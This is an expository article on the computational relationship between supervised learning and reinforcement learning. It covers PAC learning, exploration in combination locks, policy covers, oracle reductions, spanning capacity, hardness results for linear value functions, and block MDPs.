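# Whether efficient supervised learning implies efficient reinforcement learning

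## Supervised learning, reinforcement learning and efficiency

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns from examples with the correct answers attached, such as photographs labelled with the name of the animal in each, and then has to predict the answers for new examples. In reinforcement learning (RL), a program, usually called the agent, makes a series of choices in an initially unknown environment, observes what follows, and has to find a way of behaving that earns a high reward. *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) points out that in practice, RL algorithms for environments with very many states depend on supervised learning subroutines, for instance to estimate how much reward will follow from a given situation.

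This dependence raises a question about computation. If a family of patterns is easy to learn from labelled examples, is it also easy to learn to act in an environment that such patterns describe? Answering this requires exact definitions of both kinds of learning and of "easy".

### Learning from labelled examples

The standard definition comes from *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984). Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, counts that paper among the works that founded computational learning theory. The learner knows a concept class Φ, which is a set of functions on some set of possible inputs, but not which function φ* in Φ is the true one. It receives n pairs (x, φ*(x)), with the inputs x drawn independently from an unknown distribution D, and outputs a predictor. An algorithm PAC-learns Φ ("probably approximately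 correct") if, for every φ* in Φ, every D and every ε and δ, a large enough n ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predictor errs on at most a fraction ε of fresh inputs from D. Valiant also required the algorithm to run in polynomial time.

For a finite class Φ, a short argument shows how many examples are enough. The learner returns any function in Φ that agrees with all n examples. A function that errs on more than a fraction ε of inputs agrees with one random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all n with probability below (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). The class contains at most |Φ| such functions, so the chance that any of them agrees with all n examples is at most |Φ|·e^(−εn). This is at most δ once n reaches (ln |Φ| + ln(1/δ))/ε. For a class of 2¹⁰⁰ functions and ε = δ = 0.01, about 7,400 examples suffice.

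The argument leaves out how the learner finds a function that agrees with the data. If it has to try all 2¹⁰⁰ candidates at a billion per second, the search takes about 40 trillion years. Sample efficiency, which concerns the number of examples, is therefore separate from computational efficiency, which concerns running time. The number of examples grows with the logarithm of the class size, but the running time can be as large as the class itself. This gap matters for classes used in practice. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) gives the example of neural networks with n neurons. Once the weights are rounded to finite precision, the number of such networks is exponential in n.

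Sometimes the structure of a class lets a learner avoid checking every function in it. A parity function indicates whether a hidden subset of n input bits contains an odd number of ones. There are 2ⁿ parities, but each correctly labelled example gives a linear equation about the hidden subset, and Gaussian elimination solves the system quickly. Elimination fails when a random share of the labels is flipped. At a fixed noise rate, brute force needs a number of examples proportional to n and time proportional to n·2ⁿ, and the fastest method that Golowich and colleagues cite still takes time exponential in roughly n/log n.

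In regression, where the label y is a number, a problem is realizable if the average label for each input, E[y | x], is a function in the class, even if individual labels are noisy. The agnostic setting drops this assumption, and the learner only has to predict nearly as well as the best function in the class. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, show that under squared loss, realizability makes a predictor's excess loss equal its mean squared distance from the true function, so predicting well means being close to that function. Realizability can also reduce the amount of data needed. If the learner picks the function with the smallest loss on n examples, its expected excess loss is of order log |Φ|/n for realizable regression with squared loss, compared with √(log |Φ|/n) for bounded losses in general. Realizability can reduce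 computing time much more, so it matters in later results whether an RL algorithm needs a realizable learner or an agnostic one.

What the learner may output also matters. A proper learner must return a function from the class itself, while an improper learner may return any predictor that a computer can evaluate quickly. For example, finding a logical formula made of three AND-terms joined by OR that fits given data is NP-hard. But every such formula can be multiplied out into an AND of clauses with three literals each, and a simple elimination procedure learns that larger class. An improper learner can therefore return a formula from the larger class and predict just as well. Rohatgi and Foster argue that improper learning is the right comparison for RL. An RL algorithm outputs policies, which need not reveal any function in Φ, so there is no reason to expect it to yield a proper learner.

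### Learning by acting

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which the probabilities of the next state and of the reward depend only on the current state and the agent's action. The agent interacts with the environment in episodes of H steps, where H is the horizon. At each step h, the agent sees the state, chooses an action and receives a reward, and the environment then moves to its next state. A policy assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to each step and state. The value of a policy is the expected total reward in an episode. The task of reward-directed RL is to find, with high probability, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible.

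An agent that knew all the probabilities would have nothing to learn. It could use dynamic programming, which computes the best action in every state at the last step, uses those values to find the best actions one step earlier, and works back to the start. Without that knowledge, the agent has to estimate the environment from experience. When there are few enough states to list, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) puts the number of episodes needed at about S·A·H³/ε² for S states and A actions, up to logarithmic factors. No algorithm can do substantially better in the worst case.

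That bound is useless when states are camera images, because S is then far too large. The agent needs a concept class to generalize from states it has seen to states it has not. In a block MDP, for example, an unknown function in a concept class Φ maps each image to one of a few hidden states. The number of episodes that suffice then grows polynomially with log |Φ| and the size of the hidden environment, and does not depend on the number of images. RL can therefore match the pattern of supervised learning in the number of samples it needs, but whether it can do so in running time remains open.

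There are good reasons to doubt that efficient supervised learning implies efficient reinforcement learning (RL). A PAC learner faces a single fixed distribution D. Moitra stresses in *Algorithmic Aspects of Reinforcement Learning II* that RL has no such distribution, because the states the agent sees depend on its policy. A predictor trained on the states one policy visits is not guaranteed to be accurate on states that only another policy would reach, and the agent cannot collect data from those states until it has a policy that reaches them. Foster and Rakhlin use the example of a doctor, who observes the effect of the treatment prescribed but never the effects of the treatments withheld.

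The other difficulty is the lack of labels. The agent's images don't come labeled with their hidden states, and the rewards may be zero nearly everywhere, so the algorithm has to create its own prediction problems. For example, it might play action 1 in half of its episodes and action 2 in the other half, label each resulting image with the action that preceded it, and train a predictor to infer the action from the image. The predictor will learn a real difference between hidden states if the two actions lead to different ones. If both actions lead to the same mixture of hidden states, the labels are pure noise, and even a perfect supervised learner can't learn anything from them.

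### The combination lock

The combination lock is a small example of how badly an agent can do when it does not explore deliberately. The states form a chain of length H, and the agent has two actions. At each position, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it to a dead end for the rest of the episode. The correct action varies by position. The agent receives a reward only at the end of the chain, after choosing correctly all H times.

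With H = 20, an agent that plays at random succeeds with probability 1/2²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. After a thousand episodes it has about a 0.1 per cent chance of having seen any reward. Mixing random moves with the best-looking ones does not help, because all moves look equally good before the first success. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) makes this point about Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the future reward for every state and action. If the estimates start at zero, they stay there until the agent plays the whole correct sequence. The paper traces the lock back at least to work by Koenig and Simmons.

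An agent that sees the state and remembers what each action did opens the same lock quickly. It repeats the actions it knows to be good until it reaches an unfamiliar position, where it guesses. A right guess takes it to the next position, where it guesses again. A wrong guess ends its progress for that episode but shows that the other of the two actions is right. Each episode therefore settles at least one new position, and the agent knows the full combination after at most 20 episodes. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) analyses this strategy on a similar puzzle and finds an average of (N + 1)/2 episodes for N steps, or 10.5 for 20 steps. This agent receives no more reward along the way than the random one, but it is faster because it learns from reaching dead ends.

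Now suppose the agent sees a photograph of its position instead, and never sees the same photograph twice. The strategy above still works if the agent can tell from a photograph whether it is still on the chain. Supervised learning could train a predictor to do this from labelled photographs. But the agent has no labels, and to see a photograph of position 15 it must already know how to get past the first 14. The strategy relies on the predictor to get that far, so the agent can't collect all the photographs it needs before training the predictor.

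*PC-PG* (2020) describes a harder version. The first action sends the agent to one of two locks. At each position in a lock, nine of the ten actions lead to a dead end, so choosing actions uniformly at random reaches a high reward with probability 10^(−H). Each correct step also carries a small penalty, which pushes a reward-seeking agent towards the dead ends. An agent that has opened one lock must still try the other. The paper's algorithm keeps a collection of policies instead of a single one, and in the experiments this collection covered both locks almost evenly.

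### Exploration without rewards

The lock is hard because of exploration, which theorists often study by itself. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) formalized reward-free RL, in which the agent first explores without a reward function. It then receives one or more reward functions and must compute a good policy for each from the data it has already collected. For small state spaces, this takes about S times as much data as learning for a single reward function known in advance, where S is the number of states.

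For the exploration phase, they define a reward for every state s and step h that is 1 if the agent is in s at step h and 0 otherwise, and they run an ordinary RL algorithm on each reward. The resulting policies together reach every state that the agent can reach in practice. If even the best policy reaches a state with probability only 10⁻⁶, the agent cannot gather useful data there, but it loses almost nothing by ignoring the state, because the state contributes very little to any policy's value.

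A policy cover makes this precise. Write d^π(s) for the probability that policy π reaches state s, and let Ψ be a set of policies. In the definition of Golowich and colleagues, Ψ is an (α, γ)-policy cover if, for every hidden state s,

average of d^π(s) over π in Ψ ≥ α · (best possible probability of reaching s − γ).

Because of the additive error γ, the cover need not include states that are hard to reach. If no policy reaches s with probability above γ, the condition holds trivially. The multiplicative error α allows the cover to reach the remaining states less often than the best policy would, by a bounded factor. For example, if α = 1/10 and γ = 1/4, a state that some policy reaches with probability 0.85 must appear in at least 6 per cent of episodes when the agent draws its policies at random from Ψ (0.1 × (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.06). The exploration method of Jin and colleagues has a similar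 guarantee, with a multiplicative loss of at most 2SAH for every state-action pair whose state is not too hard to reach.

Rohatgi and Foster use a version with no multiplicative loss, the (1, ε)-policy cover, which must contain, for each state, a policy that reaches it with probability within ε of the highest achievable. This definition has to use the best policy in the set rather than the average over the set. If two states require opposite first actions, a fifty-fifty mixture of policies reaches each state only half of the time, and no mixture can bring both probabilities close to 1. For weaker covers, the choice between best and average matters little if the set is small, because the two differ by at most a factor of the number of policies.

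Once the agent has a cover Ψ, the remaining work is close to ordinary supervised learning. The agent runs the policies in Ψ to collect data from everywhere that matters, then fits value estimates by regression from the last step back to the first. Finding the cover is the hard part, at least when the states are images, because there are too many images to loop over and the agent cannot loop over hidden states it never sees.

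### Oracles, reductions and separations

Theorists use reductions to compare the difficulty of two problems. A reduction from problem P to problem Q is a procedure that solves P efficiently with the help of a solver for Q. The solver is called an oracle, and its running time is not counted. Rohatgi and Foster count each query as taking time proportional to its length, and call an algorithm oracle-efficient if it is correct and fast by this count. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026), a recent example, measures the efficiency of RL algorithms by how many calls they make to a supervised learning oracle and how accurate the answers must be.

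A reduction from RL to regression proves that regression is sufficient for RL, because any efficient regression algorithm then yields an efficient RL algorithm. A reduction in the other direction, from regression to RL, proves that regression is necessary, because any efficient RL algorithm then yields an efficient regression algorithm. An oracle that is both necessary and sufficient for a problem is called a minimal oracle, and it is exactly as hard to implement as the problem is to solve.

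Theory and practice disagree about how hard supervised learning is. Under plausible cryptographic assumptions, some classes of neural networks are intractable to learn in the worst case. Yet engineers train neural networks every day, and nobody can say precisely which property of natural data makes this possible. Golowich and colleagues therefore propose to take the solver as given, assuming that supervised learning is easy, and to ask what follows. They compare this with complexity theory, where researchers work out the consequences of rival hardness assumptions without knowing which of them hold.

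The choice of oracle is often ad hoc, which the same paper acknowledges as a weakness of this approach. Almost every new algorithm for block MDPs has introduced its own oracle. Some of these oracles solve min-max problems, which are harder than minimization both in theory and in practice. A powerful enough oracle makes any RL problem look easy. The strength of the assumption also depends on the data the oracle must handle. An optimization oracle must find the best fit for any dataset, while a learning oracle must do so only for independent, realizable samples. An algorithm that needs only a learning oracle is therefore a better result, because it assumes less.

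With an oracle fixed, one can prove a separation, meaning that one problem is harder than another. This is more informative than a proof that RL is hard. Theorists already knew that RL in block MDPs is at least as hard as regression over the same class; it inherits the intractability of PAC learning, as *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) puts it. For example, if the class is noisy parities and predicting them is infeasible, RL is infeasible too. But the hardness in that argument comes from prediction, which tends to work in practice. The argument holds even with a horizon of one step, where there is nothing to explore, so it doesn't show whether sequential decisions add any difficulty of their own.

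A separation can be shown in two ways. The first is to find a family of environments in which the supervised problem has a faster algorithm than RL can have. The second is to show that no efficient algorithm can solve RL even with free access to the supervised solver, which can hold whether or not the supervised problem is easy. In both cases, the extra difficulty of RL comes from something other than prediction. Golowich and colleagues add that the choice of comparison affects which differences between kinds of environment are visible. Without an oracle, block MDPs with deterministic transitions look as intractable as the hardest ones, because both contain a hard prediction problem. With an oracle that is too strong, both look easy. Regression over Φ is an oracle of intermediate strength, and relative to it the deterministic case is tractable while the general case probably is not.

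Regression over Φ is the natural comparison when the functions in Φ map observations to hidden states. The functions could instead be policies or estimates of future reward, and the exact form of the original question depends on which they are.

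## When the class contains policies or value functions

Suppose the class, Π, consists of policies. In agnostic policy learning, the agent must find a policy whose value is within ε of the best value in Π, whether or not Π contains an optimal policy. Binary classification is the special case in which each episode lasts one step, the state is the input, the action is the predicted label, and the reward is 1 for a correct prediction and 0 otherwise.

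The theory is complete for this special case. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs on which its functions produce every possible pattern of labels. A class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and the learner only has to pick the function with the fewest errors on the data. In *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2023) looked for a number that would likewise determine whether a class is learnable in RL.

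### Spanning capacity

Two simple classes show that the VC dimension cannot be that number. Suppose the states are numbered from 1 to K, the actions are 0 and 1, and no state occurs twice in an episode. A singleton policy plays 1 in one state and 0 in all others. A threshold policy with cut-off i plays 1 in every state numbered i or higher and 0 in the rest. Both classes have VC dimension 1 because neither can produce all four patterns of actions on any two states. No singleton policy plays 1 in both, and no threshold policy plays 1 in the lower-numbered state and 0 in the higher one. The two classes are about equally easy as prediction problems, but the threshold policies are exponentially harder in RL.

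Jia and colleagues capture the difference with a quantity they call spanning capacity. In a deterministic environment, each policy follows a single path. The spanning capacity C(Π) is the largest number of state-action pairs that the policies in Π collectively reach at any single step, over all deterministic environments with the same states, actions and horizon.

An example is the class of threshold policies with eight states, cut-offs from 1 to 8 and a horizon of three. Every episode starts in state 4, where action 1 leads to state 2 and action 0 to state 6. From state 2, actions 1 and 0 lead to states 1 and 3; from state 6, they lead to states 5 and 7. The policy with cut-off 3, for instance, plays 1 in state 4, 0 in state 2 and 1 in state 3. The environment amounts to a binary search for the cut-off, so the eight policies end in eight different state-action pairs, and the capacity is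 8. Li (2025) shows in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* that the capacity doubles with each further step if there are enough states, so it reaches 2ᴴ. If only one of the final pairs gives a reward, each episode tests a single policy, and with H = 20 the agent has over a million policies to try.

A singleton policy, by contrast, departs at most once from the path of the policy that always plays 0. The whole class therefore reaches at most H + 1 state-action pairs at any step in any environment, or 21 for H = 20.

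The obstacle is a shortage of data, so a supervised learning oracle would not remove it, however fast or accurate. It also affects common classes such as linear policies, which contain arbitrarily long threshold families even in two dimensions and therefore have exponentially large capacity.

If the agent has a simulator that it can query at any state and action, spanning capacity settles how much data it needs. The method builds trees. The agent draws a starting state and, for each action that some policy in Π would take there, asks the simulator for one reward and one next state. It continues from each new state until every policy in Π has a complete path through the tree. The finished tree is itself a deterministic environment, so each layer has at most C(Π) state-action pairs and the whole tree costs at most H·C(Π) queries. The reward that a policy collects on a random tree is an unbiased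 estimate of its value, and the same trees serve for all policies. Up to constants, the agent therefore needs at most

H · C(Π) · log(|Π|/δ) / ε²

queries, and Jia and colleagues prove that no algorithm can manage with fewer than about C(Π)·log(1/δ)/ε². For infinite classes, Li replaces log |Π| with the Natarajan dimension, an extension of the VC dimension to more than two actions, and proves that a term of this kind belongs in the lower bound too. An RL agent thus still pays the price that a supervised learner pays, and pays for spanning capacity on top.

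### Episodic access and the sunflower condition

To build a tree, the agent has to try a second action in a state after seeing where the first one led. It can do this with reset access, which lets it restart from any state it has already seen, whereas episodic access only lets it start new episodes from the beginning. This restriction makes little difference if transitions are deterministic, because the agent can return to a state by repeating its earlier actions. But if transitions are random and the state space is huge, it may never see the same state again.

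Jia and colleagues build their counterexample from 2²ᴴ combination locks. Each episode puts the agent in a random lock, so it practically never meets the same lock twice. In a fraction ε of the locks, the best policy earns a reward with probability 3/4, and any deviation lowers this to 1/2. In all other locks, the probability is 1/2 whatever the agent does. The agent cannot tell from the states whether it has already made a mistake, so its only useful feedback is a single noisy reward at the end. For ε = 2^(−√H), they find a class with spanning capacity at most 2^(O(√H·log H)) that takes at least 2^(Ω(H)) episodes to learn. A small spanning capacity is still necessary with episodic access, but it is no longer sufficient.

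This class is hard because its policies differ in so many states that an episode played with one policy reveals little about the rest. The sunflower condition excludes such classes. A class Π is a (K, D)-sunflower if it has a core of at most K policies and each policy π in Π has at most D exceptional states, such that for any stretch of an episode that π can produce, either some core policy could also have produced it or it enters an exceptional state of π after its first step.

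Singleton policies satisfy the condition without any exceptional states. One core policy always plays 0, and for each step h, another plays 1 at step h and 0 at every other step. In any episode, a singleton policy takes the same actions as one of these H + 1 policies. The agent can therefore play core policies at random and use each episode to evaluate every policy in Π that agrees with the actions taken, after reweighting for how often the core policies produce those actions.

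For classes with exceptional states, Jia and colleagues' algorithm POPLER first finds those that some policy reaches with probability at least about ε/D, and collects extra data from each. It can ignore the rest, as in reward-free RL. A small spanning capacity keeps the number of important exceptional states small, so the number of episodes is polynomial in K, D, C(Π), H, 1/ε and log |Π|. However, the running time grows with |Π| itself, which makes POPLER computationally infeasible for classes such as neural networks.

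Neither the sunflower condition nor small spanning capacity is enough on its own. Nobody had shown that the sunflower condition is necessary, and in August 2025 Li still listed the sample complexity of the episodic case as an open problem.

### Stronger access to the environment

Spanning capacity describes the worst environment for a class, but a real environment may be much simpler, such as a block MDP with only two hidden states per step. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, prove that an agent with only a policy class cannot always take advantage of this, even with a simulator that accepts any state. They use a combination lock in which the agent sees images instead of the hidden states. After the first step, 2ᴴ images at each step belong to the right path and about 2²ᴴ to the dead end, so a random image shows the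 right path with probability only about 2^(−H). The class has 2ᴴ policies, one for each sequence of actions, and any deterministic algorithm that returns one of them needs exponentially many queries. The paper contrasts this with an earlier result that polynomially many samples are enough in environments of this kind if the agent has reset access and a class that contains the optimal action-value function.

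Another form of help is a starting distribution μ that covers all the states the policies visit. The agent may begin an episode at any step, from a state drawn from μ, which seems to remove the exploration problem. The classic algorithm Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP) uses μ to choose a policy for each step, working back from the last. It needs polynomially many samples if Π satisfies policy completeness. This means that for every policy π in Π and every step, Π also contains a policy that takes the best action at that step, given that π will choose all later actions.

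Without any such assumption on Π, Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that even a good μ can be uninformative. In their example, μ puts a quarter of its weight on the right path of a lock, half on the dead end, and a quarter on distractor states that the agent can never reach from the real start. From the dead end, all actions earn 1 or 0 with equal probability. The correct remaining actions earn 1 from the right path and 0 from a distractor, so their average payoff under μ is one half. If the agent gets only the last action wrong, the right path earns 0 and a distractor earns 1, so the average is still one half. Any other sequence leads to the dead end, where the average payoff is also one half. Every fixed sequence of actions therefore has the same average payoff from μ, and the agent still needs exponentially many samples.

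In an intermediate case, the class contains an optimal policy but lacks policy completeness. PSDP can fail in this case, and under a natural condition on μ its worst-case complexity is exponential in the horizon. As of 2025, it was not known whether every algorithm must fail. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) revisits this setting, so the 2025 account may be out of date.

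With both μ and reset access, the agent in the example with distractors can restart repeatedly from a single image and learn what each action earns there, which separates the right path from the distractors. Krishnamurthy and colleagues extend this idea to an algorithm for block MDPs that works with any policy class, provided that μ satisfies a somewhat stronger coverage condition. From sampled images, the algorithm builds a policy emulator, a small MDP in which every policy in Π has almost the same value as in the real environment. It needs no class of decoders, and the number of samples is polynomial in log |Π| and the size of the hidden environment, but the guarantee does not cover running time.

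Feedback from an expert can replace much of this access. Jia and colleagues consider an expert that gives the agent the optimal action values in each state it visits. If Π contains an optimal policy, the number of samples needed is polynomial in log |Π|, H and 1/ε, regardless of the spanning capacity C(Π). If Π contains no optimal policy, the agent may still need on the order of C(Π) samples.

### Linear value functions

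The functions in the class can instead estimate future reward. The action-value function q^π(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following policy π afterwards. An optimal policy has action-value function q*, and v*(s) is the largest value of q*(s, a) over the actions a available in s. An agent that knows q* can act optimally by choosing the action with the highest value.

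The simplest assumption is that q* is linear. For each step h,

q*(s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩,

where φ(s, a) is a known vector of d features and θ_h is an unknown vector of weights. The matching supervised problem is linear regression. Given n noisy labels, least squares finds the weights by solving d equations in d unknowns, in roughly nd² + d³ arithmetic operations.

Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved in 2021 that RL under the same assumption can require a number of samples exponential in the smaller of d and H, even with a simulator. Their environments have exponentially many actions, but a follow-up construction needs only a number of actions that grows slowly with d and H.

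If v* is linear in known features as well, and the number of actions is a fixed constant, polynomially many samples suffice. One approach keeps every set of weights that fits the data so far, follows the set that predicts the highest reward, and discards it if the actual reward is lower. Each failure rules out a new direction in the space of weights, so the agent soon runs out of wrong candidates. However, finding the set that predicts the highest reward is a difficult optimization problem. Kane and others proved in 2022 that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn in this setting, even with deterministic transitions and a constant number of actions, unless NP = RP, which would mean that randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly.

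The proof encodes a satisfiability problem in an environment. Suppose a logical formula has n variables and clauses of three literals each, and exactly one assignment w* makes every clause true. Finding w* is hard even when it is known to be unique. The state of the environment is the current assignment w together with the step number. If w is not w*, some clause is false, and each of the three actions flips one variable in that clause. Because w* makes the clause true, at least one of these variables has a different value in w*, so at least one action brings the agent closer to w*.

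An agent that arrives at w* at step l earns a reward of 1 with probability (1 − l/(H + n))^r, for a fixed whole number r. An agent that has not arrived by step H earns it with probability (1 − (H + D)/(H + n))^r, where D is the number of variables that still differ from w*. An optimal policy reduces D by one at each step, so its value from distance D at step l is

v* = (1 − (l + D)/(H + n))^r.

This function is linear in suitable features. If the variables take the values +1 and −1, then D = (n − ⟨w, w*⟩)/2, so v* is a polynomial of degree r in the variables of w. The features are all products of up to r different variables. The agent can compute them without knowing w*, which affects only the weights. With n = 20 and r = 3, there are 1,351 features. The value of an action is the value of the state it leads to, so q* is linear too.

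Suppose that a fast RL algorithm exists. A program can simulate the environment for it, because the transitions depend only on the formula and the program can check whether the algorithm has reached w*. The program cannot calculate the reward for a failed episode, which depends on D. But with H = 8,000 in the example, this reward is nonzero with probability below 2 in 100 million, so the program can always return zero and the algorithm will almost certainly never see a reward that differs from the true one. An agent that finds w* within 20 steps earns the reward with probability above 0.99. A near-optimal policy must therefore lead to w*, so the fast RL algorithm would solve the formula.

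In 2023, Liu and others strengthened the result to an exponential lower bound on running time. They assume the randomized exponential time hypothesis, under which randomized algorithms need exponential time to decide whether a formula with three literals per clause can be satisfied.

Efficient algorithms do exist under the stronger assumption that the action-value function of every policy is linear in φ, provided the agent has a simulator. In *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial $q^{\pi}$-Realizability* (October 2025), Karimi and Tan study an intermediate case, in which q^π is linear for every policy π in a given class Π and the agent has to compete with the best policy in Π. This assumption is stronger than linear q* if Π contains an optimal policy, but their definition does not require that.

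An infinite class Π of policies with linear values does not guarantee efficient learning. Karimi and Tan show this first for greedy policies, which choose the action with the highest score under a second set of d′ known features and some choice of weights. Finding a policy within 0.05 of the best in Π is NP-hard, even with a simulator and only two actions. For softmax policies, which turn the scores into probabilities, they show that under the randomized exponential time hypothesis, and for small enough ε, any randomized algorithm needs time at least exponential in about the cube root of d. Both proofs start from the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a formula as possible.

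### Where the labels come from

Least squares fails in these settings because the agent lacks the labels it needs. To get an unbiased label for q*(s, a), the agent would have to take action a in state s and then act optimally until the end of the episode, which it does not yet know how to do. The problem is ordinary regression only at the last step, where the label is the reward.

If every policy has a linear action-value function, the agent can avoid this problem. It runs its current policy π from many states and actions to get unbiased labels for q^π, then fits them by least squares. It switches to the greedy policy for the fitted values and repeats. The new policy's values are also linear, so the next regression is again realizable. Under Karimi and Tan's assumption, however, the improved policy may lie outside Π, where values are not guaranteed to be linear.

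The other standard remedy is to work backwards, using the estimate q̂ for step h + 1 to build labels for step h. Each label is the reward plus the largest value of q̂ in the next state. These labels are easy to compute, but their average may not be a function in the class. Suppose that action a gives no reward and leads to a state worth 1, while action b gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Both actions are worth 1, so a single feature equal to 1 for both represents q* perfectly. If the agent overestimates the later state at 1.1, the labels average 1.1 for a and 1 for b. No weight fits both, because the class can only assign the two actions the same value. The small error at the later step makes the regression problem at the earlier step unrealizable, and such errors can build up over a long horizon.

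Bellman completeness rules this out. It requires that for any function in the class for step h + 1, the average label built from it is in the class for step h. Li points out that adding a function to a class can destroy Bellman completeness, even though it never makes a realizable supervised learning problem unrealizable. This can happen because the average label built from the new function may lie outside the class.

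In a linear MDP, completeness follows from the way the environment works. The features φ describe the transitions as well as the rewards, so that the probability of moving to state s′ is ⟨φ(s, a), ν(s′)⟩ for some unknown vectors ν(s′), and the expected reward is linear in φ. For any function f of the next state,

E[f(s′) | s, a] = Σ f(s′)·⟨φ(s, a), ν(s′)⟩ = ⟨φ(s, a), Σ f(s′)·ν(s′)⟩,

where the sums run over all next states s′. The average label is therefore linear in φ(s, a) whatever estimate the agent plugs in, including a badly wrong one.

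Jin, Yang, Wang and Jordan showed in 2019 that this is enough for a fast algorithm. Their agent runs least squares backwards from the last step and adds a bonus to each estimate. The bonus is large where the data contain few similar feature vectors, so the agent explores unfamiliar parts of the environment. The bonus itself is not linear in φ, but the identity holds for every f, so the regression at the previous step remains realizable. The number of episodes and the running time are both polynomial in d, H, 1/ε and the number of actions, and do not depend on the number of states.

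Bellman completeness for linear functions alone does not give this freedom, because labels that include a bonus can fall outside the class. But in 2024 Golowich and Moitra found an algorithm for that case that runs in polynomial time when the number of actions is constant. All of these algorithms receive φ in advance. If the agent has to learn the features of a linear MDP from experience, the problem is called a low-rank MDP.

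## When the class maps observations to hidden states

The functions in Φ can also be decoders, which identify the hidden state behind an observation. A decoder does not recommend an action or estimate a reward, and the agent still has to learn what its actions do in each state.

### Block MDPs

*Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding* (Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2019) named the block MDP, which earlier papers had used without naming. A block MDP has S hidden states, A actions and a horizon of H steps. At step h, the environment is in a hidden state s and draws an observation x from the emission distribution O_h(x | s). The agent sees x but not s, and chooses an action a. The reward depends only on s and a, and the environment moves to hidden state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a).

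The definition also requires the emission distributions of different hidden states to have disjoint supports, which means that no observation can come from two hidden states. There is therefore a decoder φ* that maps every observation to the hidden state that produced it. The agent knows a class Φ that contains φ*, but it does not know φ* itself, the transition probabilities or the emission distributions. An environment of this kind is Φ-decodable. The probability of observing x′ after taking action a at observation x is

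P(x′ | x, a) = P_h(φ*(x′) | φ*(x), a) · O_{h+1}(x′ | φ*(x′)).

The old observation x appears on the right only through its hidden state φ*(x).

A robot in a maze of eight rooms can try to move north, east, south or west, and a move through a door succeeds with probability 0.9. Its camera always points north and returns an image made up of 10,000 black or white pixels. The image of a room varies with the lighting. Suppose that a door leads east from room 4 to room 5, and that room 5 produces a particular image with probability 0.001. If the robot tries to move east from room 4, it sees that image next with probability 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, whichever image of room 4 it saw before. If the camera could turn, the hidden state would also have to include its direction, as it does for the robot in *Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics* (2022). Dann, Agarwal and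 colleagues (2018) give a similar example in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, of a computer game in which the hidden state records the position of every object on a grid and the agent sees a rendered 3D view.

*Exploring and Learning in Sparse Linear MDPs without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2023) uses decision trees as a concrete class Φ. A tree of depth 3 checks one pixel, then a second and a third that depend on the earlier results, and outputs one of the eight rooms. Such a tree contains seven pixel checks and eight room labels, so there are 10,000⁷ × 8⁸, or about 1.7 × 10³⁵, ways to fill it in. The natural logarithm of this number is only 81. Three pixels would rarely identify a room in real photographs, so a class of neural networks is more plausible there.

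### When an observation does not determine the state

If rooms 3 and 7 look exactly alike, the same image can come from either room, so no decoder exists. Merging the two rooms into one hidden state solves the problem only if every action has the same effect and the same reward in both. If going east from room 3 leads to the exit but going east from room 7 leads into a wall, the robot's chance of reaching the exit from the merged state depends on how it got there.

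Memory can help identify the hidden state. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, point out that an algorithm can treat the whole history as one observation, or only the last few images, as is common for Atari games. If the robot can enter room 3 only from room 2 and room 7 only from room 6, and rooms 2 and 6 look different, the last two images usually show which room it is in. They can fail after an unsuccessful move, when both images may show the ambiguous room. Even when two images are enough, pairs of images do not generally form a block MDP, because consecutive pairs share an image, and in a block MDP the new observation depends on the old one only through the hidden states. *To Distill or Decide?* treats the block MDP as the special case in which the latest observation alone reveals the state.

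Du and colleagues list imperfect sensors among the things block MDPs can model. Blur is harmless as long as each blurred image can come from only one room. But if the camera returns a black frame 1 per cent of the time in every room, a black frame doesn't reveal which room the camera is in. Over 20 steps, about 18 per cent of episodes contain at least one black frame.

Whether a changing background fits the definition depends on how it changes. If the pattern on a screen in each room changes at random at every step, it is part of the emission distribution. A sunset that looks the same in every episode is also allowed, because the emission distributions may vary with the step. Weather that varies between episodes but persists within each one violates the definition. Rain in the current image makes rain in the next image more likely, even when the room is known, so the formula for P(x′ | x,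 a) fails although a perfect decoder for the rooms exists. The formula holds again if the hidden state includes the weather, but this requires more states. Two kinds of weather increase the number of states from 8 to 16, and 20 lamps that are independently on or off throughout an episode increase it to more than eight million.

Decodability also does not require that images of the same room resemble each other or that the decoder be easy to find. For example, each image could contain the encrypted room number, with one decoder in Φ for every possible key. This is a valid block MDP, even though the images may look like noise to an agent without the key.

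If emission distributions can overlap, the environment is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). An agent in a POMDP may need to remember its past observations and actions to choose well. In a block MDP, the latest observation is enough, because an optimal policy can decode it into the hidden state and take the best action for that state. An agent that knew φ* could replace each image with a room number and solve an ordinary MDP with eight states. Steier notes that the sample bounds for small MDPs then apply, with the number of hidden states in place of the number of observations.

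Du and colleagues concede that assuming disjoint supports looks severe, but cite earlier results showing that efficient learning is impossible without this assumption if rewards can depend arbitrarily on the hidden state. For example, in a combination lock where every image is blank, the agent cannot tell whether it is still on the right path, so each episode tests only one sequence of actions.

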